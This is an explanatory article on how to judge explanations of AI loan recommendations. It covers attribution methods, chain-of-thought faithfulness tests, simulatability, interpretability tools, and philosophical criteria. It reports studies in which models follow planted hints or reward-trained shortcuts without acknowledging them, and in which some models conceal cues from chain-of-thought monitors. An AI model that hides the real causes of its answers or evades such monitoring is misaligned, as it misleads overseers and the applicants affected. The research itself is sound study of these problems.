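Developers can instead have the model reason first. It writes in its chain of thought that the income is low and that several payments are missing, then recommends refusal. This is an improvement because the network calculates the recommendation from text that includes these reasons, so they can influence it. An evaluator can also delete or change a step and see whether the recommendation changes.

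However, the application is still part of the text from which the network generates its answer, so the postcode can affect the recommendation directly without appearing in the chain of thought. The network may also have been likely to write "refuse" from the start, and the reasoning may then fit the answer without having contributed to it. A chain of thought can therefore be part of the calculation and still leave out what decided the case. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens, but they are hard to compare because, as Moshkovitz and colleagues observe, researchers have tested chains of thought against incompatible notions of faithfulness.

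A bank could also calculate an attribution for its scoring network and have a language model put the numbers into sentences. The text would be easier to read than a chart, but it would be no more faithful to the network than the attribution is, and the language model might make mistakes in the wording.

### Baselines and disagreement between methods

The shares of −15 and −25 came from comparing the applicant with an average one. Suppose the bank instead compares the applicant with the others in a pile for manual review, who all have missed payments, average incomes and a score of 40. Missed payments now get a share of 0, because everyone in the pile has them, and low income gets −20. Both attributions are correct. The first explains why the applicant scored lower than the average applicant, and the second why the applicant scored lower than the rest of the pile. Miller found that everyday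 explanations also draw a contrast with an alternative, but here the software's settings determine the alternative, and someone who sees only the shares can't tell what it was. Some of the methods that Lundberg and Lee discuss require the user to choose the values for comparison.

Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Twenty-two of them almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One recalled a loan refusal where one method showed that a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another showed that it counted against it.

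Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed more on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs each than on a set of defendants with seven, perhaps because more inputs leave more room for disagreement. Even with seven inputs and a neural network, for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods there were some defendants for whom the inputs one method ranked near the top tended to be near the bottom of the other's list. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into segments.

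Two methods can disagree and both be right about the network, because they may measure different things. Some methods measure the effect of a tiny change in an input, while SHAP measures the effect of replacing the input with typical values. If a network treats everyone with more than two missed payments alike, one fewer would make no difference for an applicant with five. A method based on small changes would therefore give missed payments no weight, while SHAP might give them a great deal. The officer would see two conflicting charts of "importance", with no indication that they measure different things.

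When Krishna and colleagues showed another group of practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness.

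### How often anyone checks

In a paper presented in July 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have produced explanation methods faster than ways of telling whether they work. They used a language model to review 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences. It classified 77% as mainly proposing a new method and only 11% as containing a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. A little over half claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a study with users. These figures are approximate because the model agreed with the researchers on only 88% of a small sample of answers. They also cover only what the papers claim, not the quality of their tests.

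Passing a test for faithfulness may be only weak evidence that a method's explanations are faithful, because a method can pass one kind of test and fail another. One kind alters the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. Another scrambles the model's weights and checks whether the explanation changes.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Nine had used only readable models, which are faithful by construction, so the main results concern the 34 who had used post hoc methods. Fifteen of the 34 said they had not known how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight had assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Ease of use and popularity were much more common reasons for choosing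 a method than rigorous research behind it.

Most of the 34 checked the explanation in some way, but the most common check was a comparison with expert knowledge, which mainly tests plausibility. Only 12 used a quantitative measure.

The sample is small, and about 70% of the 34 worked at universities, so it is weak evidence of what banks or hospitals do, though researchers would probably check more carefully than most. Despite all this, 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and they cite earlier research in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

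## Are the reasons a language model gives the ones that produced its answer?

Researchers can test a language model's stated reasons by adding a sentence to the input that might change its answer. If the sentence does change the answer, it is one of the causes of that answer, and they can check whether the model mentions it. They need this indirect test because nobody can look up the model's true reasons and compare them with the ones it states.

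### The hint test

Suppose a bank wants to test the language model that reads its loan applications. An evaluator would proceed like this:

1. Run the model on an application and record the recommendation, say approval.
2. Run it again on the same application with one added line: "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one."
3. Keep the case only if the recommendation has changed to refusal.
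4. Read the stated reasons for the refusal and note whether they mention the manager.

If the recommendation changed for 20 of 100 applications, and the reasons mentioned the manager in five of those, the acknowledgement rate for the hint is 25%. The rate excludes the other 80 applications because a hint that had no effect isn't a reason for the answer. Some answers also change by chance, since the software often picks words partly at random, so a careful evaluator repeats the runs or corrects for this.

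Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they gave models reasoning tasks with features such as worked examples whose right answers followed a pattern of position, or an authority figure suggesting an answer. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their chains of thought. The essay *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that this rules out the simple picture in which a question affects the answer only through the written reasoning.

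In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions, ranging from a user's opinion to a leaked answer key. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length did not indicate completeness. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

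Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, several of them released around the beginning of 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of these. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of such cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and in 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

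The models were least likely to acknowledge two kinds of hint, both of which have close equivalents in a bank. When the hint made it look as if the model had already given a certain answer, the models acknowledged it 35.5% of the time. When it was an opinion from the user, they acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. A model's stated reasons are therefore least likely to be complete when it reviews its own earlier recommendation or reads a colleague's note in the file.

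These percentages depend heavily on how the cases are classified. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. When the hint was a user's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed with each other barely more than they would have by chance. A ten-point gap between two models may therefore reflect only how the cases were classified, though a fifty-point gap is hard to explain this way.

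The rates also depend on which text one reads. In a simple keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought contained words that referred to the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. That may be too strong, because a final answer is much shorter and leaves out most of what the chain of thought contains. Whatever the cause, a loan officer who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

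### The test on newer models

The hint test works only if models follow hints, and newer models do so less often. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) quote Anthropic's statement in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness" at the time. They expect any test that relies on models' mistakes to stop working as the mistakes disappear.

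The hint test still works, since models released in 2026 follow planted hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. Some of the newest models rarely mention the hints they follow. Several companies now publish only a summary of the chain of thought, so readers can't always tell whether the hint was missing from the full chain of thought or only from the summary.

Models seem to mention harmful hints far more often than helpful ones. In an experiment cited by Young, which used 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones, possibly because a model can argue soundly for a correct answer without referring to the hint that led it there, but has little besides the hint to support a wrong one. If so, a note that pushes the model towards a bad recommendation is more likely to show up in its reasons, which gives the officer some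 protection in the cases that matter most.

### What a missing mention means

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to counting every unmentioned hint as unfaithfulness. It argues that a network's computation may not translate into a step-by-step account at all, so a text in that form will leave things out without being false. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* adds that sentences in a chain of thought usually help the model reach its answer, and mentioning the hint may not help. On this view, the hint nudges the reasoning towards an answer, and the model doesn't necessarily make up the reasoning after settling on one.

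In the bank example, the manager's note might lead the model to focus on the applicant's missed payments. The model would then cite them and recommend refusal. The missed payments are real and contributed to the refusal, but the explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the note's influence.

This is a fair defence of the chain of thought as a record of reasoning, but it doesn't make the reasons an adequate explanation. The officer wants to know why the system recommended refusal instead of approval. The model recommended approval the first time, when the file contained the same missed payments. Only the manager's note differed, so the note explains the refusal, but the model didn't give it as a reason.

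Many researchers nevertheless treat a chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI, treated the technique as a way of making models interpretable.

### Tasks that a model can't do without writing

The hints in these tests are easy to use. A model that reads "the answer is A" can answer without working anything out, so it has no need to mention the hint in its chain of thought. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025), METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, argued that the results might therefore be weak evidence about harder tasks. The paper compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces the next word. If a task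 takes more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and continue from them, and a reader can see those results if the text is intelligible.

METR tested this with mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten of its attempts. Each came with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to small puzzles. One consisted of two emails about a brainteaser in which a donkey bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8. According to the second email, adding 4 to the brainteaser's solution gives the answer to the mathematics problem. The model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long and add 4 to get 15.

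For each clue, METR measured how likely the model was to decode it without writing anything. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard to decode this way. METR found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps of its reasoning nor mentioned the clue, and those three may have been labelling errors. When the clues were easy, the models often did not mention using them, as in the earlier experiments.

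The result is impressive, but METR counted a chain of thought as faithful in a relaxed sense if it either acknowledged the clue or contained every major step. In one of METR's illustrations, a model claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then calculates the answer as the clue suggests. This counts as faithful because it includes all the steps, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know where the answer came from. Under the stricter standard of acknowledging the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues.

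The models also tended to ignore the clues, so METR wrote a rather unnatural prompt to make them use the clues reliably. The prompt may have made them mention the clues more often than they otherwise would.

METR then tested whether a second model could tell from the chain of thought that the first had used a clue, without seeing the clue. The second model caught 99.3% of such cases, and about 99% even with the easiest clues. It also raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the runs without a clue. Such a detector is very useful for a developer who wants to find out whether a model cheats, but would be less useful as a routine alarm. If a model used a clue in 10 runs out of 1,000, the detector would catch nearly all 10 but also wrongly flag about 38 others.

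METR's objection doesn't help much in the loan case. The model needs no calculation to count a postcode or a manager's opinion against an applicant, so it can do this without writing anything. The scratchpad is more likely to reveal a complicated plan, such as a scheme to deceive the bank, than a simple prejudice. METR was mainly interested in such plans.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* extended related experiments to more models and found that the need for written reasoning depended on the model as well as the task. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most simple cues but was average at concealing them, while GPT-5.5 concealed the most and was only moderately easy to influence. Some models mentioned cues that they could have used silently. A stronger model may be able to skip writing out steps that a weaker one needs to write, so that its scratchpad reveals less. OpenAI reported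 in September 2026 that the chain of thought of its new model GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Another way to test stated reasons is to see whether they help someone predict the model's answers to similar cases, a property researchers call *simulatability*. A predictor, either a person or another language model, sees the original case, the model's answer and a related case, and guesses how the model will answer the related case. The predictor then guesses again after reading the stated reasons.

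Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit as a share of the possible improvement. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the reasons and $A_1$ the accuracy with them, the measure is

$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

If a predictor is correct for 80 of 100 applicants without the reasons and 86 with them, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, which gives a score of 30%. A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean that the reasons made prediction worse.

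They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most tasks resembled the bank's, such as predicting from a short profile whether a patient had heart disease or whether a person earned more than $50,000. The two cases in a pair came from real datasets and usually differed in one or two characteristics. Five other language models served as predictors.

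The stated reasons improved the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. The results were similar when the predictors read chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. The benefit varied considerably by subject, averaging 42.8% of the possible improvement for predictions of diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

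In 5% to 15% of cases, however, the reasons led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, so the principle it had stated hadn't decided the case.

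In the results on income, predictors went wrong more often than usual when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. This suggests that the models had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, and doesn't support the idea that they mainly hide socially awkward reasons. Some errors were unavoidable because the models answered inconsistently, but this explains only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, the reasons achieved 35.6% of the possible improvement, while a perfect account of its usual answers would have achieved 77.8%.

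All these predictors were language models, and a loan officer may read the same text differently. Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used human predictors as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) varies the design by changing only the question, not the background text, to test whether the reasons carry over to another question about the same facts.

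A model's reasons might improve prediction even if they didn't come from the process that produced the answer, because any sensible explanation can remind the predictor of what usually matters in such cases. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's reasons with reasons that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The model's own reasons improved prediction more in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For example, the Claude models' own reasons achieved 30.2% of the possible improvement, while reasons from other families achieved 28.0%.

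Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. This advantage seems real but small, since an outsider with no access to the model's workings could provide around nine-tenths of what the predictors gained from the model's reasons. Most of the benefit therefore comes from reasons that would be a good guess about any competent model.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested privileged knowledge in a different way and found no evidence of it. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, then trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. This result is compatible with that of Mayne and colleagues if a model's knowledge of itself is mostly knowledge of its habits, because the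 outside models in their experiment had not been trained on data about the model they were explaining, whereas those in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment had been trained on as much data about the model as it had about itself.

### Finding causes without asking the model

Karvonen and colleagues also built a system that runs experiments to find the causes of odd answers. It runs a model on real user requests, picks out unexpected behaviour, changes the request in various ways and counts how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that multiplied a random fraction by a number called "max" and added another called "min". With the values 10 and 2, the code could return anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or otherwise misstated it in 26 of 30 attempts. When the system renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", the error occurred only once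 in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had caused it.

This method applies the changed-postcode test thousands of times, without anyone choosing in advance which factor to test. A full investigation costs only one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured effects of the changes but not the written explanations that the system draws from them, many of which they expect to be partly wrong or incomplete.

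Models trained on these measured effects learned to predict well what would change their own answers, even for kinds of requests that hadn't occurred in training. Training models to explain their answers in free text was less successful. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. It seems easier to teach a model to answer "would this have changed your recommendation?" than "why did you recommend this?", so an officer who suspects a particular factor may do better with the narrower question.

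### Looking inside the network

All of these tests compare inputs with outputs. Researchers can also examine the calculation itself, which sometimes differs from the model's description of it. In the best-known example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59.

One group of the model's internal features estimated the sum's approximate size. In parallel, another group worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Combining an estimate in the nineties with a final 5 gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

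The model's description is a correct way to add 36 and 59, so nobody would doubt it without looking inside the model, but the model actually used a different method. It probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add by being trained to get sums right. Nothing in the training required its explanation to match its method.

Researchers at MIT describe differently how language models add. According to IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, they found that models represent numbers as points on spirals and add them by rotating the spirals, somewhat like the hands of a clock. They confirmed this by altering the models' internal activity and observing the effect. Neither account includes carrying digits.

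Models may still know something about their internal states. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, Jack Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added this pattern to a model's activity while it was answering an unrelated question, and asked whether it could detect an injected thought. With the most favourable settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and identified the concept about 20% of the time. In some cases it did so before it had written anything that the concept could have influenced, so it can't have inferred the answer from its own text.

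One success in five is far too few for a bank to rely on. The task was also easier in one respect than explaining a refusal, because the model only had to report that a concept was active, not that it had caused a decision.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined which internal states a model can put into words. They started from the observation that people have access to only a small part of what their brains do. Their technique identifies patterns of internal activity that make particular words more likely later in the text, and they call the set of these patterns the J-space. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the J-space lies within a band of the network's intermediate layers.

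Anthropic reports that once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and interacted normally, but lost its more demanding abilities. Most of what the model does, including grammar and the recall of simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space.

If this is right, how much a model can report depends on the kind of thinking behind the decision. A recommendation that combined several facts step by step probably went through states that the model could put into words. A quick association between a postcode and bad debt might not have, in which case the model couldn't report it even with every incentive to. METR's results also suggest this. But the J-space contains what a model is able to say, and the model may still leave it out.

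Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, which developers might hope to use instead of the model's own account of its reasons. None of the tools helped a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.8, predict from a conversation whether a certain change to the prompt would alter another model's behaviour. They also didn't help two other strong models, and an automated overnight search for better ways of using the tools did not change the result.

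The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they almost never reported that the first had caused the second. One tool did so for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect. In the loan case, such a tool might show the officer that the model had represented the postcode and was about to refuse, but not whether the postcode caused the refusal.

The same kinds of tools had worked well in earlier experiments, where researchers trained an unusual habit into a model and others had to find it. A planted habit tends to show up as something unrelated to the conversation, while the cause of an ordinary answer is usually one of many things visible in it. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether better tools could find the missing connection in the same data. Their test excluded methods that alter the model's internal activity, as in the work on addition,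 because these come close to running the experiment whose outcome the predictor had to guess.

### Reasons that have no human concept

All these methods assume that a person could understand the true reason if the model or a tool stated it. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) question this in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They suggest that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, and they call these *xeno-representations*. A bank's model might group applicants by a spending pattern that predicts default quite well but matches no concept anyone has.

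Part of their argument is mathematical. A description is a finite string of symbols, and one can put all such strings in a numbered list. The argument treats the set $\mathcal{Z}$ of a network's possible internal states as infinite. Each distinction the network could draw divides $\mathcal{Z}$ into the states that have some property and those that don't, so there are as many possible distinctions as there are subsets of $\mathcal{Z}$. Georg Cantor proved that the subsets of an infinite set can't all be put in a numbered list, so there must be distinctions that no description picks out.

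The argument is valid, but it proves very little about actual models. It also applies to the bank's old points table. If scores could take any value between 0 and 100, there would be more sets of scores than sentences to describe them, yet the bank uses only the set of scores below 50. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of the possible distinctions are arbitrary and that only experiments can show which ones a model uses. They also point out that real networks store numbers with limited precision. A network with $N$ possible states has $2^N$ possible distinctions, and someone could in principle describe them all, although many of the descriptions would be too long to read.

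Their other evidence is more suggestive. Networks that process signals from electronic noses and touch sensors learn useful distinctions that people have no everyday words for. Language models are a less obvious case because they learn mainly from human writing, and Pierucci and colleagues agree that much of what these models represent should match human categories. Researchers have so far found mostly familiar concepts inside models, but this is weak evidence that there is nothing else to find, because they have generally looked for concepts they could already name.

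A missing word doesn't imply a missing concept. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, and an English speaker can learn the difference from a few examples. An officer might likewise learn to recognise an unnamed spending pattern from twenty applicants who have it and twenty who don't. The argument is a problem only where examples and long descriptions also fail to convey the concept.

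Researchers could measure how often that happens. One of the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested, the natural-language autoencoder, turns a pattern of internal activity into a description and then tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Anything missing from the reconstruction was lost in the translation into words. A poor reconstruction might only reflect the tool's limitations, but if tools improved and some patterns still couldn't be reconstructed well, the case for xeno-representations would be stronger.

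Pierucci and colleagues add that researchers can locate a representation, record when it is active, and alter it to see what changes, all without being able to say what it means. A bank's developers could thus establish that a pattern they could not interpret had turned an approval into a refusal. That explanation would be faithful, and the developers could use it to find out which applicants the pattern affects. But an officer told that pattern 4,117 caused the refusal could not judge whether that was a good reason to refuse a loan.

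## What must an explanation do to be adequate for the person deciding?

A loan officer who learns only that pattern 4,117 caused a refusal has a faithful explanation but can't use it. Philosophers, psychologists and a US standards institute have each described what else an explanation needs. Their accounts overlap enough to give a list of criteria for judging the explanations the officer sees.

### Why this rather than that

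Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton argues that whether a cause explains an event depends on the question a person is asking, so the same cause may explain it to one person and not to another. An Indian farmer may explain a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may cite the government's failure to store enough food. The farmer wants to know why there is a famine this year and not in other years, and the official wants to know why there is one in India and not in other countries.

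Lipton calls the alternative that did not happen the *foil*. The bank's network gave the applicant 20 points because of a low income and missed payments. Suppose the officer remembers a customer with an equally low income but no missed payments, who scored 50 and got the loan. The missed payments explain the difference. If the officer is instead thinking of a customer with an average income who scored 40, and who also missed payments, the low income explains the difference.

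David Lewis's earlier account required only a cause of the event that would not also have caused the foil. Lipton shows that this is too easy to satisfy. If the network had recommended a loan for a wealthy customer who had also missed payments, the applicant's missed payments would pass Lewis's test, because they helped cause the applicant's refusal and could never have caused a refusal of the wealthy customer. But they wouldn't explain why only one of the two got the loan. Lipton therefore requires a difference between the cases, usually a cause that is present in one and has no counterpart in the other.

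Lipton compares this to a controlled experiment. Ideally, one would compare a case with the same case had things turned out differently. A doctor can't do this with people and has to compare one patient with another, but an evaluator testing software can come close by running the same loan application again with one detail changed. Lipton leaves open what to do when there are several differences, as there often are in lending, where an applicant may differ from the average applicant in both income and payment record.

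Bas Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a why-question as a combination of three things:

$$Q=\langle P_k,\,X,\,R\rangle$$

Here $P_k$ is the fact to be explained, $X$ is the set of alternatives the asker contrasts it with, and $R$ is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason the asker wants. "Why does the blood circulate?" may call for a mechanism (the heart pumps it) or a function (it carries oxygen to the tissues). "Because the score was below 50" and "because the bank wants to avoid losses" answer different questions about the same refusal. The words "why did the system recommend refusal?" specify only $P_k$, while $X$ and $R$ depend on the officer and the situation.

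On this account, a why-question can also rest on a false assumption. If the officer asks why the system recommended refusal when it actually recommended a second opinion, the right response is to correct the mistake. A language model that lists reasons for the refusal instead has failed, however good those reasons seem.

Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours what happened over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers. In one of his examples, a university admits a smaller share of women than of men because women apply more often to departments that reject most applicants. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate. If the university rejects a woman called Janet, her sex therefore adds nothing to the explanation once we know she applied to the history department. Similarly, a loan officer should be suspicious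 of explanations like "people from this area often default", because a fact about the applicant's own finances may make the area irrelevant.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen leaves too much to the asker, because without limits on the relevance relation his theory allows almost anything to explain almost anything. An officer who believed in astrology could ask for an astrological reason, and the applicant's star sign would count as an explanation. Van Fraassen accepts that even a witch's spell could be relevant to some question, and relies on the later evaluation of answers to rate it poorly. Kitcher and Salmon reply that any constraint strong enough to exclude such answers would commit him to judging theories by an objective standard beyond fit with the observations, which he rejects.

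This is a serious problem for a general theory of science but much less of one for the bank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* distinguishes two ways in which explanation might depend on people's interests. The first, which is harmless, is that different people want different things explained. The second, which is controversial, is that even after someone has fully specified what needs explaining, their interests still determine whether something explains it. An officer needs only the first kind, because the officer chooses the question but whether an answer is true depends on how the network actually works.

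Despite these disputes, the idea that explanations are contrastive has unusually broad support. The philosopher Khalifa notes that van Fraassen and Lipton both defended it, although they were leading opponents over whether explaining the evidence best is a reason to believe a theory.

### What people expect, and what NIST asks for

Miller's survey found that people explain things in conversation and fit the explanation to what they think the other person already knows. He illustrates this with an imagined program that identifies small animals in pictures. A user asks why it labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, and it answers that the animal has eight legs, whereas beetles have six. The user asks how it counted the legs, and it highlights them on the picture so the user can check. When the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, the program replies that it can only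 classify arthropods.

Miller also concluded that citing probabilities is less effective than citing causes. "Seven in ten applicants with this payment record default" leaves people unsatisfied unless someone adds why those applicants default, for instance because they already struggle with other debts. But a satisfying explanation may not be the most useful one for making a decision, and a loan officer may still want the figure.

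Miller warned that AI researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what a layperson will find useful. Jonathon Phillips, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise said in Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) that an explanation that satisfies an engineer "might not work for someone with a different background". In a 2020 draft, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues concluded that no single explanation suits everyone. They also assessed how well people's own explanations met the standards they proposed for machines.

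The final version, from NIST (2021), contains four principles:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outcomes and processes.
- *Meaningful*: individual users can understand the explanations.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanations correctly reflect how the system produced its output.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions for which its developers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

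The accuracy principle requires explanations to be faithful. The principle about limits requires more than warnings, because the system must withhold its recommendation in unsuitable cases. But an explanation could satisfy all four principles and still answer a question the officer didn't ask, or give the officer nothing to act on and no way to check it.

### Six criteria

Combining the theories with the NIST principles, and adding what a decision-maker needs in order to act, gives six criteria for an adequate explanation:

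1. It answers the question that the user asked.
2. It is faithful.
3. This particular user understands it.
4. It bears on a choice that the user can make.
5. The user can check it.
6. It comes with a statement of when not to trust the system.

One way to test such a list is to look for an explanation that fails only one criterion and is inadequate for that reason. Each explanation below meets the other five criteria.

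An adequate explanation answers the question the person is asking. A bank's system can recommend the full loan, a smaller loan or refusal. The loan officer expected a smaller loan and asks why the system recommended refusal. The screen shows that the applicant would have got the full loan without the missed payments. This is true and easy to confirm, but it explains why the system didn't recommend the full loan, not why it didn't recommend a smaller one. Perhaps the missed payments and existing debts together ruled out a loan of any size. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) points out that the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind, reveals what they expected and hence what they don't know. A system that always assumes the same foil misses this information.

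A faithful explanation gives the real reason for a recommendation, and an explanation can be clear and relevant without doing so. *Explainable artificial intelligence* (Miller, 2019), a chapter for general readers, gives an example. You buy a book by Daniel Dennett in a shop, then find an online retailer recommending the same book. You suspect that your credit card company has sold your data. When you click a link for an explanation, you read that you recently looked at another book whose buyers often bought Dennett's as well. Miller notes that this would reassure many people but may not be the real reason, because the retailer may simply have too many copies to sell. If the site let you delete the other book from your history, you could check whether the recommendation disappeared.

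Whether an explanation is understandable depends on who is reading it. "The output changes if credit utilisation falls by one standard deviation" may be clear to the developer, but the officer may need to be told that the system would recommend approval if the applicant were using half of their credit card limit instead of nearly all of it. Someone who can't follow an explanation can't act on it or check it, but in this case putting it in plainer terms is enough to solve the problem.

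Whether an explanation is adequate also depends on what the officer has the power to do. Suppose the bank lets officers overrule the system if they find an error in the file or know something the system doesn't, but doesn't let them change the pass mark. An applicant scores 45, and the screen shows that head office raised the pass mark from 40 to 50 that morning. This is a good explanation of why the system recommended refusal instead of approval, and the officer can confirm it from a memo. A manager reviewing the new pass mark would want to know this, but it gives the officer no grounds for overruling the system.

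An explanation that the officer can't check may be no better than a bare recommendation. Suppose the screen shows that the applicant owes £3,000 to another lender, according to a credit agency that doesn't disclose the lender's name. The system did rely on this debt, and the officer would overrule it if the debt belonged to someone else of the same name, but the officer has no way to find out. If the explanation included the lender's name and an account number, the applicant could settle the matter with one letter. The effort required also matters, because people may not bother with a check that takes too much work.

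A statement of the system's limits doesn't answer "why?", so strictly speaking it accompanies the explanation, but leaving it out can ruin an otherwise excellent explanation. Suppose a fruit picker's application fails because of low income in the last three months. The screen correctly shows this reason and the income that would have been enough, and the payslips confirm the figures. But the officer isn't told that the network was trained only on people with steady salaries, or that its scores for seasonal workers are little better than guesses. Every check the officer makes will increase their confidence in a recommendation that deserves none. David Gunning of DARPA told Communications of the ACM that users need enough detail about a system to know when they should and shouldn't trust it.

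An overall accuracy figure doesn't provide this. Miller imagines a model that is 99% accurate at deciding who needs an operation, used on a million people of whom only one needs it. The model would recommend surgery to about 10,000 people who don't need it. Any of them who heard only that it was 99% accurate would wrongly conclude that the operation was almost certainly necessary.

### Three explanations on the officer's screen

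These criteria can be applied to three explanations the officer might get for the applicant with 20 points. The first is a table of attributions, with −15 for low income and −25 for missed payments. The second is the counterfactual that the network would have recommended approval if the applicant had not missed payments. The third is a paragraph by a language model that read the same application and also recommended refusal: "The applicant's modest income leaves little room for further repayments, and the recent missed payments suggest difficulty in managing existing commitments. On balance, the risk is too high."

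| Criterion | Attributions | Counterfactual | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | Partly: explains the score, not the refusal | Yes, if the officer expected approval | Partly: argues for refusal without naming an alternative |
| Faithful | Yes, for the score, if calculated in full | Yes, for the change it describes | Unknown |
| Understood | Easy to misread | Probably | Yes, as English |
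| Bears on a choice | Shows which documents to check first | Yes, if the missed payments are in doubt | Gives grounds to agree, few to object |
| Can be checked | Figures in the file, yes; the shares, only with special software | Yes, by running the application again | Facts, yes; their role in the refusal, no |
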